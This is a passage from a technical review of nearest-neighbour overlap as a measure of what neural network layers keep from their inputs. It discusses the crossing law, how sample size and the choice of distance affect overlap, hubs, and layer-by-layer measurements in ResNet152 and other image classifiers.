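Both calculations amount to counting the points that cross the edge of a neighbourhood. *From Plato to Aristotle* generalises this in a theorem called the crossing law. The theorem applies to any input, its k nearest neighbours in space A, and any threshold distance from that input in space B. X is the number of these neighbours that lie beyond the threshold in B, and Y is the number of other inputs that lie within it. The number of A's neighbours missing from the input's k nearest neighbours in B is always between X and Y. If X and Y are equal, exactly k inputs lie within the threshold. These are the input's k nearest neighbours in B, so exactly X of the neighbours from A have been replaced.

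At the threshold where X and Y have the same expected value, κ, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ, and the expected loss of overlap is about κ/k. On the stretched plane, X is the number of points inside the disc but outside the ellipse, and Y is the number inside the ellipse but outside the disc. For a = 4, κ/k is about 0.41, so with k = 100 the expected number of replacements is within about 4.5 of 41.

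The law requires independent inputs and distances in B that still vary continuously once the distances in A are known. A layer that maps many inputs to exactly the same point breaks the second condition, because their distances tie. The theorem is proved, but its use for prediction is untested. The planned test needed an estimate of how distances in the two spaces are related, and every candidate estimator failed a preliminary check on artificial data.

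The law explains why overlap at a fixed k can change as N grows. More inputs bring the kth neighbour closer, so the comparison takes place at shorter distances. A rougher formula describes the result when few neighbours change:

1 − overlap ≈ (d/2) × σ.

Here d is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. σ is how much distances in B scatter among inputs at the same distance in A, near the edge of the neighbourhood. This scatter is converted to A's units and divided by the distance in A. For a plane stretched by a factor a slightly above 1, the estimated loss is (a − 1)/π, which agrees with the exact formula.

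### Three possible limits

*From Plato to Aristotle* offers a conjecture about what happens as N grows without bound and k stays fixed, for inputs drawn from a smooth surface. Its derivation is heuristic.

- **The overlap tends to 1** if, on a small enough scale, the two spaces differ only by a uniform rescaling at each point. The Mercator map of the world is an example. It enlarges Greenland far more than Africa, but around any one place it stretches all directions equally.
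- **The overlap tends to a value between 0 and 1** if both spaces are smooth but one stretches some directions more than others. The stretched plane belongs here, since its distortion is the same at every scale.
- **The overlap tends to 0** if inputs that are arbitrarily close in one space remain apart in the other, so that σ grows without limit.

Layers that fold their input don't fit this scheme well. The layer that computes |x| places inputs from opposite sides of zero arbitrarily close together, as in the third case. But about half of each input's neighbours in the layer still come from its own side, so the overlap tends to one half. The overlap for the two sheets tends to one half for the same reason. The third part of the conjecture therefore seems to need a stricter condition.

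A limit of zero would not prove that a layer loses information either. Overlap falls to zero in the limit when a layer deletes a continuous coordinate, but it could also do so under an invertible map that scrambles inputs on ever finer scales, as encryption does.

### The dispute over larger samples

The conjecture bears on a dispute about whether vision and language models come to represent the world in the same way. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model's representations of images with a language model's representations of their captions. At k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 when they searched for neighbours among 1,024 pairs, and 0.008 among 15 million. When they instead set k to one hundredth of the sample, the overlap stayed stable as the sample grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure, such as broad categories,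 and differ in finer similarities.

*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall at least partly to the change of scale. At k = 10, moving from 1,024 inputs to 15 million reduces k/N from about 1% to less than one in a million, so the two scores measure agreement at very different distances. The same paper reports tests on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs:

| Pairs compared at k = 10 | Median change in overlap per doubling of N |
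|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| Two training runs of one language model | −1% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

For the vision–language pairs, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. At equal k/N, the medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, but those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Scores from samples of different sizes can therefore be compared at the same k/N, as long as k is not too small.

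Koepke and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They describe overlap at a fixed k as a measure that becomes finer as the sample grows. As a control, they compared pairs of models that both process images or both process text. These pairs kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger samples, so they write that the decay is "not a metric artifact". This is compatible with the crossing law, in which the sample size sets the distance at which neighbours are compared, and the pair of models determines how many neighbours are shared at that distance. The decay shows that agreement between vision and language models weakens at short distances, but it doesn't show that their agreement in the small sample was spurious.

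Tests that don't enlarge the sample also support the coarse reading. Koepke and colleagues averaged the representations of each image category and correlated the distances between these averages across models. The correlation was 0.79 between vision and language models, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that, under matched conditions, the centres of large clusters agreed better across the two kinds of model than random points or points within a cluster did.

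### From pairs of models to layers of one model

These experiments compare different models, and the overlap between them can fall because an image and its caption each contain details that the other lacks. A hidden layer gets all its content from its input, so its overlap with the input can fall towards zero only if the map from input to layer merges inputs or rearranges them on fine scales.

The crossing law and the effect of k/N also apply to hidden layers, because they require only two sets of distances between the same items. Input overlaps measured at k = 10 are therefore not directly comparable between a study that uses 1,000 inputs and one that uses 50,000. The conclusion about coarse structure does not carry over, so whether a layer keeps broad groupings better than fine ones has to be measured separately, at several values of k/N.

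### When overlap does limit the loss

A high overlap guarantees something even if nothing is known about the map. Suppose a decoder takes a representation and returns one of its k nearest neighbours in the layer, chosen at random from a stored collection. The probability that this is one of the original input's k nearest neighbours equals the overlap. If no input appears on more than M neighbour lists in the input space, the representation reveals at least

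overlap × log₂(N/M) − 1

bits about which of the N inputs produced it. When the decoder succeeds, at most M candidates remain, and the subtracted bit covers the uncertainty about whether it succeeded. With 10,000 inputs, an overlap of 0.8 and M = 40, the guarantee is 5.4 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify an input. Hubs, which are points that appear on very many lists, raise M and weaken it.

This guarantee doesn't cover details smaller than a neighbourhood, but under strong conditions perfect agreement can guarantee that those are kept too. Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014) proved in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs* that neighbour lists alone determine all the distances, up to a common scale, in the limit of a dense sample. The number of dimensions d must be known, and k must grow faster than N^(2/(d+2)) (log N)^(d/(d+2)). A layer with the same neighbour lists and the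 same low dimension as the input space would therefore have the same geometry. Hidden representations usually vary in too many directions for this result to apply.

Otherwise, fine detail requires limits on how much the layer stretches distances. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) describes layers f with known limits μ and ν, so that for any two inputs

μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖.

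The ratio τ = ν/μ is the distortion. If μ is above zero for all pairs of inputs, the layer never merges two inputs, and overlap isn't needed to show this. Overlap is useful when the limits μ and ν hold only for inputs that are close together, because the layer can then still merge inputs that are far apart.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies one linear map plus a shift within each. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) shows that such a network can therefore merge inputs in only two ways. A region can collapse into fewer dimensions, or two regions can map to some of the same points. A lower limit on local stretching rules out the first, and in a dense sample the second reduces the nearest-neighbour overlap.

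The size of this reduction follows from counting. Suppose a distant input lands on the same point as x, the data are equally dense around both, and k is large. Around that point in the layer, at least a fraction 1/(1 + τᵈ) of the neighbours come from the distant region. If p is the fraction of inputs that have such a partner, then

p ≤ (1 − overlap)(1 + τᵈ).

Without distortion, an overlap of 0.95 means that at most 10% of inputs have merged with a distant one. On a plane with a distortion of 2, this bound rises to 25%. In ten dimensions, with a distortion of only 1.5, the bound is uninformative unless the overlap exceeds 0.98.

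A lower limit μ on stretching also limits the effect of noise. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, show that an error of size δ in the representation causes an error of at most δ/μ in the reconstructed input. A network can be mathematically invertible and still have a μ so small that rounding errors ruin the reconstruction. Limits that hold on one dataset may also fail on another. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested Glow, an image generator built to be exactly invertible, after training it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an average error of about 0.00006, but the computation overflowed to infinity for 37% of texture photographs and for every image of uniform random noise.

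## How the choice of distance changes the result

An input overlap compares two lists of neighbours, and the analyst chooses the distance used to make each list. For images, this is usually the straight-line distance between pixel values. For representations, it is usually straight-line or cosine distance. Changing either distance can change the overlap, even if the network and the inputs stay the same.

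### Pixel distance

In a simple example, a black image contains a vertical white line one pixel wide and L pixels long. Black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels have the value 1. The squared distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

If a one-pixel-wide line of L pixels moves one pixel to the side, L pixels turn black and L others turn white, so the squared distance from the original image is 2L. A blank image differs from the original only in the L pixels of the line, so its squared distance is L, which makes it the nearer neighbour. Moving the line by 50 pixels also gives 2L, so pixel distance doesn't distinguish small shifts from large ones.

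Pixel distance handles shifts better when lines are thicker. If a line is w pixels wide and moves by s pixels, with s no larger than w, the squared distance between the original and shifted images is 2sL, compared with wL between the original and the blank image. The shifted line is therefore nearer as long as it moves by less than half its width. This is why pixel distance works tolerably for large, smooth shapes and badly for fine detail. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, first presented in 2019, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism for textures, where a shift that people barely notice can change the distance a lot.

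Suppose a collection contains the thin line in many positions, along with many images that have only a few white pixels. In pixel space, the line's nearest neighbours are the almost empty images. In a layer that represents the line the same way wherever it appears, its nearest neighbours are the shifted lines. The two lists share no images, so the overlap for this input is 0. A layer that copied the pixels would score 1, so overlap falls here as the network gets better at recognising lines.

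This loss of overlap does not show whether the layer has lost the line's position. The overlap is zero whether the layer maps all the shifted lines to the same point or to different points close together. The position is lost in the first case, but a decoder may still recover it in the second.

### Other distances between inputs

A perceptual distance passes both images through a separate trained network, often the image classifier VGG, and measures the straight-line distance between their activations at one layer. This distance reflects the content of the images better, but Charpiat and colleagues point out that the choice of layer is arbitrary, as are any weights for combining several layers. Overlap with such a reference also compares two networks, so it can't show that the network under study has lost a detail if VGG discards that detail too.

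A task-based distance comes from labels. *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues, 2020) describes how earlier methods learned a linear projection of the inputs and then used straight-line distance, while newer ones train a deep network to place inputs with the same label close together. In the extreme case, two inputs are at distance 0 if they share a label and 1 if they don't. Input overlap then becomes label overlap, which doesn't measure what the layer keeps about the input beyond its label.

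Charpiat and colleagues instead derive a similarity from the network under study. Suppose a small training step changes the weights so that the output f(x) rises. If f(x′) rises almost as much, the network has difficulty treating x and x′ differently, and they count as similar. For small steps the effect depends on the gradient g(x), the list of rates at which f(x) changes with each weight. The normalised similarity is

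g(x)·g(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖).

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient g(x) with respect to the weights is x itself, so the cosine similarity between two inputs' gradients is the ordinary cosine similarity between the inputs. In a deeper network, the product g(x)·g(x′) sums products of the two inputs' activations, with more weight on neurons that affect the output more. This measure doesn't require choosing a layer. Charpiat and colleagues proved that, in a network without shared weights, two inputs with equal gradients have equal activations in every neuron that influences the output.

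Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so equal gradients guarantee only that weighted averages over positions are equal. Sharing weights in this way can solve the problem of the shifted line. If the network moves its filters one pixel at a time and averages over all positions before the output, and the line stays away from the edges, then the line and its shifted copy produce the same output whatever the weights. Their gradients are therefore equal, and their similarity is 1.

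However, this similarity is circular as a reference for input overlap, because it ignores whatever the network ignores. A layer can discard those details without losing any overlap. The similarity also takes a lot of computation, because each gradient has one entry per weight. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) looks for a shorter description that needs only an ordinary forward pass.

Text has no obvious counterpart to pixel distance, because tokens are symbols, not quantities. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared later layers with the first layer instead of with the raw text.

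### Euclidean, cosine and whitened distance

Three distances between representations x and y are common:

- **Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖.
- **Cosine distance** is 1 − x·y/(‖x‖ ‖y‖). It depends only on the angle between x and y as seen from the origin.
- **Whitened distance**, also known as Mahalanobis distance, is √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. *HOLE* (2025) notes that this equals Euclidean distance after multiplying the data by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction the same variance.

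Three distance measures can each give a different nearest neighbour for the same point. For example, the point could be (1, 0) in a sample where the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 4 and 0.4, respectively.

| Candidate | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Whitened distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.999 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
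| (−1, 0) | 2.00 | −1 | 0.50 |

The nearest neighbour of the point (1, 0) depends on the distance used. By cosine distance it is (3, 0.1), which lies in almost the same direction from the origin. By Euclidean distance it is (0.5, 0.8), which has the smallest straight-line distance. By whitened distance it is (−1, 0), because a difference of 2 in the first coordinate is small compared with how much that coordinate varies across the data.

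Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbours only when the vectors differ in length. For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so the vector at the smallest Euclidean distance also has the largest cosine similarity, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) points out.

Whitening removes some of the false losses described earlier, because invertible linear maps don't change whitened distances. If the analyst whitens both the inputs and the layer, the stretched plane and the photographs with the amplified pixel keep all their neighbours. Whitening also makes it possible to detect the deletion of a thin coordinate, which now counts as much as any other. With cosine distance, unequal stretching still generally changes the neighbours, as Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding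 Models?*

However, whitening also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, and it needs many more inputs than neurons. If N inputs pass through a layer with N − 1 or more neurons, whitening normally puts every pair of inputs at exactly the same distance, so no input has a nearest neighbour. For example, a sample of 4,000 inputs is too small to use with a layer of 4,096 neurons.

### Dimensions with very large activations

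In some language models, a few coordinates of a representation are far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four transformers, including XLNet, with 768 coordinates per layer. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much such coordinates matter by computing the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens, then recomputing it without the coordinates that contributed most to it. The table gives the share of the variance in the original similarities that the new ones explain. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is included for comparison.

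| Representation | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, last layer | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word2Vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 almost completely determines which tokens look similar. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

It matters whether a large coordinate varies. If it has the same value c for every input, it cancels out of Euclidean distances. Its effect on cosine distance is less obvious. Write u and v for the remaining coordinates of two representations. When c is much larger than u and v, the cosine distance is approximately

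‖u − v‖² / (2c²).

When all representations share a large constant vector, cosine distance ranks neighbours almost exactly as Euclidean distance does. Subtracting the mean from every representation removes this vector, and the cosine ranking then depends on the angles between the centred representations. A large coordinate that varies from input to input is a worse problem, because it dominates both distances even after the mean is subtracted.

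Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared the neighbour lists of 30 sets of representations from vision, language and combined models, using samples of 1,000 captioned photographs and k = 10. Subtracting each model's mean and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised the overlap for every pair. They suggest that the mean is largely a bias specific to each model, and that removing it may leave other biases.

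One large coordinate could therefore bring a layer's input overlap close to chance, even if the other 767 preserved the neighbours well. Large coordinates are also not necessarily the ones that affect the model's predictions most. When Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the predictions most.

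Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This resembles whitening but leaves correlations between coordinates in place. After standardisation, similarities between words agreed better with human judgements, and the apparent decline in quality in later layers disappeared. A fall in input overlap towards the end of a language model could have the same cause, so the calculation is worth repeating with standardised coordinates. How much the overlap would change is unknown, because they correlated similarities and did not compare neighbour lists.

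### Flattened and averaged maps

A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its filters, so a layer with 512 filters and a 7 × 7 grid produces 25,088 values. An analyst can put them all in one long list, which is called flattening, or average each filter's values over the grid, which leaves 512.

An image can have different nearest neighbours depending on whether a layer's feature map is flattened or averaged over positions. Suppose we compare an image of a thin line, L pixels long, with a blank image and with a copy in which the line is shifted so that it doesn't overlap the original. A filter responds with 1 at each pixel of the line and 0 elsewhere. In the flattened map, as in pixel space, the squared distance from the original is 2L to the shifted line and L to the blank image, so the blank image is nearest. In the averaged map, the shifted line is at distance 0 and is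 the nearest neighbour. Overlap with pixel space is therefore high for the flattened map and low for the averaged one, although both come from the same layer.

Averaging a layer's responses over the grid discards their arrangement. Unless the network itself averages at that point, the next layer still receives the full grid, so any loss of overlap after averaging may come from the analysis and not from the layer. The same problem arises when an analyst averages over tokens in a language model. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) tracked neighbours through the layers of 31 language and embedding models in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*. They list this pooling step and the method of finding neighbours among the choices on which their measurements depend.

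### Distance concentration

In high-dimensional data, the nearest and the farthest points may be almost equally far away. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives a short derivation for points whose m coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution:

1. The squared distance between two points is a sum of m terms, one per coordinate. If each term has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum has mean mμ and standard deviation σ√m.
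2. The distance itself is therefore about √(mμ).
3. Its standard deviation is about σ/(2√μ), which does not depend on m.
4. The relative spread is the ratio of the two, σ/(2μ√m), and it shrinks towards zero as m grows.

For Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, the Euclidean distances between points also have a standard deviation of about 1 when there are many coordinates. With 100 coordinates the average distance is about 14, so distances vary by about 7%. With 10,000 coordinates the average is about 141, so they vary by about 0.7%. Using a different distance doesn't necessarily prevent this loss of contrast. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) notes that it also affects a family of alternatives to Euclidean distance, and Lopez Fune derives a similar result for cosine similarity.

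Concentration makes neighbour lists fragile, because the second neighbour can replace the first as soon as a disturbance exceeds the small gap between their distances. By the rough formula given earlier, a 1% scatter in distances replaces about 5% of the neighbours if the data vary in 10 directions, and about 25% if they vary in 50. Concentration does not lower the overlap by itself, since a layer that only rotates its input keeps every neighbour in any number of dimensions.

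Chan and colleagues compared a language model with a version that had undergone long further training by reinforcement learning. The overall geometry of the representations remained similar, but at k = 10 the Jaccard index between the cosine neighbour lists averaged only 0.48, which corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.65. They conclude that the training reorganised the local geometry, but small distortions spread over many dimensions could also have produced this result.

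Lopez Fune's experiments used 500 random points with independent coordinates in up to 10,000 dimensions. This is a worst case in one respect, because real data vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates. Adjacent pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, for example, and so are many neurons.

### Hubs

High dimensions also produce hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. The k-occurrence of a point is the number of neighbour lists on which it appears. Each input has a list of k neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. If neighbourhoods are roughly symmetric, most points have a value near k. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) uses a standard measure of hubs, the skewness of the k-occurrences. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high values. Antihubs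 are points that appear on no list. According to *GICDM* (2026), hubs and antihubs become more pronounced in Gaussian data as the number of dimensions grows.

If two images have a and b white pixels, and none of these coincide, the squared distance between the images is a + b. The nearest neighbour of an image that shares no white pixels with any other is therefore the image with the fewest white pixels. This is how a blank image becomes a hub, the nearest neighbour of many other images.

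The squared Euclidean distance from a point x to a candidate y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. The term ‖y‖² is the same for every x, so a candidate close to the centre of the data is more likely to appear in any point's list of nearest neighbours. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, this term accounts for about a third of the variance in squared distance among the candidates.

Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes that advantage. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), the skewness for Gaussian data at three increasing numbers of dimensions was −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 before scaling, and 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37 after. At the highest number of dimensions, giving every point the same k-occurrence would have required changing 61% of the neighbours before scaling and 12% after. The relevant number of dimensions is again the number of directions in which the data vary. *Breaking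 the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) attributes this finding to Radovanović and colleagues, whose work on hubs is the standard reference.

Hubs can raise or lower overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, k = 10, and 100 hubs fill half the places on every neighbour list in the layer.

- **Only the layer has hubs.** If every input appears on exactly 10 lists in the input space, the hubs have 1,000 places there, against 50,000 in the layer. At most 1,000 of those 50,000 can match, so the overlap can't exceed 0.51.
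- **Both spaces have the same hubs.** Each list then contains five of the same 100 names. Even if the lists are otherwise random, they share 0.25 names on average. The overlap is 0.025, or 25 times the chance level of 0.001.

Shuffling the inputs does not correct for shared hubs, because it pairs the hubs of one space with ordinary points in the other and brings the overlap back to 0.001. Calibration would therefore report a real relation between the spaces, but this relation concerns which inputs are central and reveals little about which particular inputs are similar. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares neighbour lists for scientific articles, also warns that its reference level does not remove the effect of popular neighbours.

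### Tests that change the distance

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, show that a few outliers can badly distort neighbour overlap when closeness is measured by the dot product x·y. They took a set of points, moved 2% of them far away in random directions, left the rest in place, and compared the new set with the original. One test used 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and the other used 10,000 representations from an image classifier. In both, the overlap fell to almost zero as the outliers moved farther away.

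Soares and colleagues attribute the fall to hubs, and a simple count shows how the outliers become hubs. The dot product is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths, so a very long vector has a large product with every point on its side of the origin. The smaller sample has 20 outliers, and an ordinary point has a positive product with about half of them, which is enough to fill a list of 10. By a similar count, Euclidean distance should avoid the problem. The outliers would drop off the other points' lists and lose their own neighbours, leaving an overlap of about 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96.

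Soares and colleagues propose a score that depends less on such accidents. It is the share of triplets for which "a is closer to b than to c" is either true in both spaces or false in both. Moving 2% of the points leaves about 94% of triplets untouched, whichever distance is used. They computed the score with both Euclidean and cosine distance for three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With either distance, the score between images and their labels was higher in the larger models. However, most triplets compare points that are far apart, so the score is less informative about close neighbours.

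The unit of distance seems to affect the result less than the choice of distance measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) counts a shared neighbour only if its distance is also similar in both spaces, which requires putting the two sets of distances on a common scale. Using a different percentile of the distances to set that scale hardly changed the results across 204 pairs of models.

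All these tests compare two models, or a set of points with an altered copy. No published study appears to have recomputed the overlap between raw inputs and hidden layers with several distances. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), for instance, defines overlap with Euclidean distance and checks its findings over a wide range of k. Comparing several distances would take little compute, because it needs no new training. The experiment would keep the network and the images fixed and compute the overlap for raw, centred and standardised representations, finding the inputs' neighbours with both pixel distance and a distance that tolerates small shifts.

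## What happens in networks trained to classify images

In networks that classify photographs, each photograph typically loses most of its pixel-space neighbours in the first few layers, long before photographs of the same class cluster. The most detailed measurements come from Doimo and colleagues, who studied ResNet152, a convolutional network with 152 layers that assigns photographs to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used the sample described earlier, 90,000 photographs from 300 classes, with k = 30. Two unrelated spaces would share about 0.03% of these neighbours by chance.

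### From pixels to classes

At the first layer, a photograph keeps only about 20% of its neighbours from pixel space, and after about layer 34 it keeps practically none. Between adjacent layers, after the first and up to layer 142, it keeps about 95% of its neighbours, and half of them change over 20 to 30 layers. If exactly 5% were lost at random at each layer and none returned, half would be gone after only 14 layers, so either some neighbours return or the true overlap between adjacent layers is nearer 97%.

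The label overlap stays low for most of the network. It is 0.10 at layer 142, about 30 times the chance level, and then rises to about 0.2 at layer 145, 0.5 at layer 148 and 0.72 at layer 151. The rise is uneven across photographs. At layer 151, some have neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others have almost no neighbours from their own class. Doimo and colleagues compare this uneven rise to nucleation, in which crystals form at scattered points in a liquid.

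The neighbours also change abruptly in these last layers. The overlap between adjacent layers drops to 0.55 at layer 142 and drops again near layer 151. The 2020 paper gives 0.61 for the second drop. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives 0.31 and places the drop at the final average pooling, where the network itself averages each filter's values over a 7 × 7 grid, reducing 100,352 numbers to 2,048. The thesis reports the same late rise in label overlap for ten convolutional networks from four families.

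### Light and dark photographs

To find out what structure the early layers remove, Doimo and colleagues looked for peaks in the density of the photographs at each layer. They estimated the density around each photograph from the distance to its 30th-nearest neighbour, and merged two peaks if the dip between them was too shallow to be statistically reliable.

In pixel space, most photographs belonged to two large peaks, which roughly separated light images from dark ones. By layer 34 there was only one peak. Two large peaks appeared again at layer 97, but these mainly separated animals from man-made objects. They still held 97% of the photographs at layer 142 and then split into smaller peaks for individual classes. The number of peaks depends on the method. The thesis reports 49 peaks in pixel space when the neighbourhood size is adapted to each photograph, four of which hold more than 10,000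 photographs each.

The light–dark division follows from how pixel distance works. If two images x and y have P pixel values each, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the squared distance between them splits exactly into two parts:

‖x − y‖² = P(x̄ − ȳ)² + ‖(x − x̄) − (y − ȳ)‖².

The first part compares average brightness, and the second compares what remains after subtracting that average from every pixel. If average brightness varies a lot across a collection, the first part largely determines which images are neighbours.

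Pixel overlap can drop whether a layer erases information or only rearranges it. For example, suppose two layers both subtract the average from every pixel, but one discards the average and the other stores it in a single extra neuron. In the second layer, brightness contributes only (x̄ − ȳ)² to the squared distance. For a ResNet152 input, which has 150,528 values, this is 150,528 times less than in the input. The two layers therefore have almost the same neighbours and the same input overlap. However, a decoder can recover the whole photograph only from the second layer, by adding the average back, because the first has lost the brightness.

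### Hubs at layer 34

Layer 34 also has extreme hubs. One photograph is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others, or 84% of the sample, while the average photograph appears on only 30 neighbour lists. The ten most frequent photographs appear on almost half of all lists. Most of them show simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. To check this impression of simplicity, Doimo and colleagues computed the entropy of each photograph's pixel values, which is low when a few values dominate. Neighbours at layer 34 had lower entropy than randomly assigned ones.

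These ten hubs account for only part of the lost overlap. If each appears on about 45,000 lists, they fill 450,000 of the 2.7 million places, or one sixth. Less extreme hubs may fill many more. The same photographs already appear on many lists in pixel space, and on even more towards layer 34, so hubs may also explain some of the overlap that remains in the layers before it.

### Sample size, k and simpler images

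Doimo and colleagues repeated their analysis with other values of k and N. The late rise in label overlap was similar over a wide range of k and became unclear only at k = 300, where a photograph's list of neighbours is long enough to include every other photograph in its class. When they enlarged the sample, they increased the number of classes and the number of photographs per class in proportion, and kept k at a tenth of the class size. The ratio k/N therefore fell as the sample grew, but the late rise remained. They checked label overlap and overlap with the output in this way, but not input overlap.

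The result also depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the label overlap is already about 0.78 in pixel space, because the digits are centred and similar in size. Doimo and colleagues shrank the digits to between 20% and 40% of their original size and moved them to random positions. The label overlap in pixel space fell to about 0.17, close to the chance level of 0.1, although the digits were still legible. For these altered digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the label overlap began to rise after layer 34 and rose more gradually than for ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the sudden late change seen with ImageNet probably reflects the complexity of that task.

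On ordinary MNIST, where most pixel neighbours share a label, the first step of a network can still replace most of them. Hryniowski and Wong followed pairs of neighbours through LeNet-5 at k = 15, counting a pair if either digit was on the other's list. Their table contains about 666,000 pairs that were neighbours in pixel space:

| Fate of the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer neighbours after the first convolution | 455,000 | 68% |
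| Separated at a later operation | 182,000 | 27% |
| Neighbours at every step up to the output | 28,700 | 4% |

Some of the separated pairs may become neighbours again later.

Hryniowski and Wong treated the convolution and the ReLU after it as separate operations, so the 68% applies to the convolution alone. The convolution is a linear map plus a constant for each filter. The first convolution in LeNet-5 normally has six filters and produces several times as many values as the image has pixels, so a linear decoder can reverse it for almost any weights, although small errors may grow if the filters respond only weakly to some patterns. Most of the pixel neighbours in this network therefore disappear at a step that need not lose any information.

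### Why another score shows a gradual change

Earlier studies of similarity between layers had found smoother changes. Many of them used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from two tables, K and L. Each contains the similarity of every pair of inputs in one of the two layers, computed after centring the data. The score is

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) tr(LL)),

where tr(KL) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. Linear CKA measures similarity by the dot product.

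Doimo and colleagues used linear CKA and overlap to compare each layer with the output on 5,000 photographs. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers onwards, while the overlap rose only near the end. They attribute the difference to the scale of structure that each measure detects. Linear CKA responds to broad divisions, such as animals versus objects, which emerge in the middle of the network and help with the final classification. Overlap at small k rises only when the closest neighbours match.

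Linear CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can give very different scores for the same two layers. Suppose there are 300 classes of equal size, half of them animals and half objects. The output places the two groups at +1 and −1 along one axis and adds a vector of length 1 for each class, perpendicular to that axis and to the other classes' vectors. An earlier layer separates only the two groups, and the remaining differences between its representations are small and random. Linear CKA between this layer and the output is 0.998, because the group difference affects every pair of images, while the class difference mainly affects the one pair in 300 that shares a class. With 90,000 images and k = 30, the overlap is 0.0007, because each image's neighbours in the earlier layer are a random selection from its group.

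Gaussian CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance. When Doimo and colleagues made this similarity fall off very quickly, so that only close pairs counted, the score tracked the overlap, including its sudden rise. With a slower fall-off, the score changed more gradually.

The thesis also describes linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the layers of ResNet152. Their accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth, and their accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124. A linear probe can therefore extract much of the class information from layers where the nearest neighbours do not yet reflect it.

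### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without significant loss. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it at each layer of 14 image classifiers. Their method uses the ratio μ of the distances from each point to its second and first nearest neighbours. If points lie evenly in d dimensions, half of these ratios exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 but only 1.007 for d = 100. The estimate that fits N observed ratios best is

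d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

In most of the networks, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell. For the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, it was about 12 for ResNet152 and 25 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Networks with lower values in this layer tended to make fewer classification errors (a correlation of 0.94). In ResNet152, the peak is at layer 34, where images have kept almost none of their nearest neighbours from pixel space and the hubs are most extreme. An untrained VGG-16 did not show this rise and fall, so training causes it.

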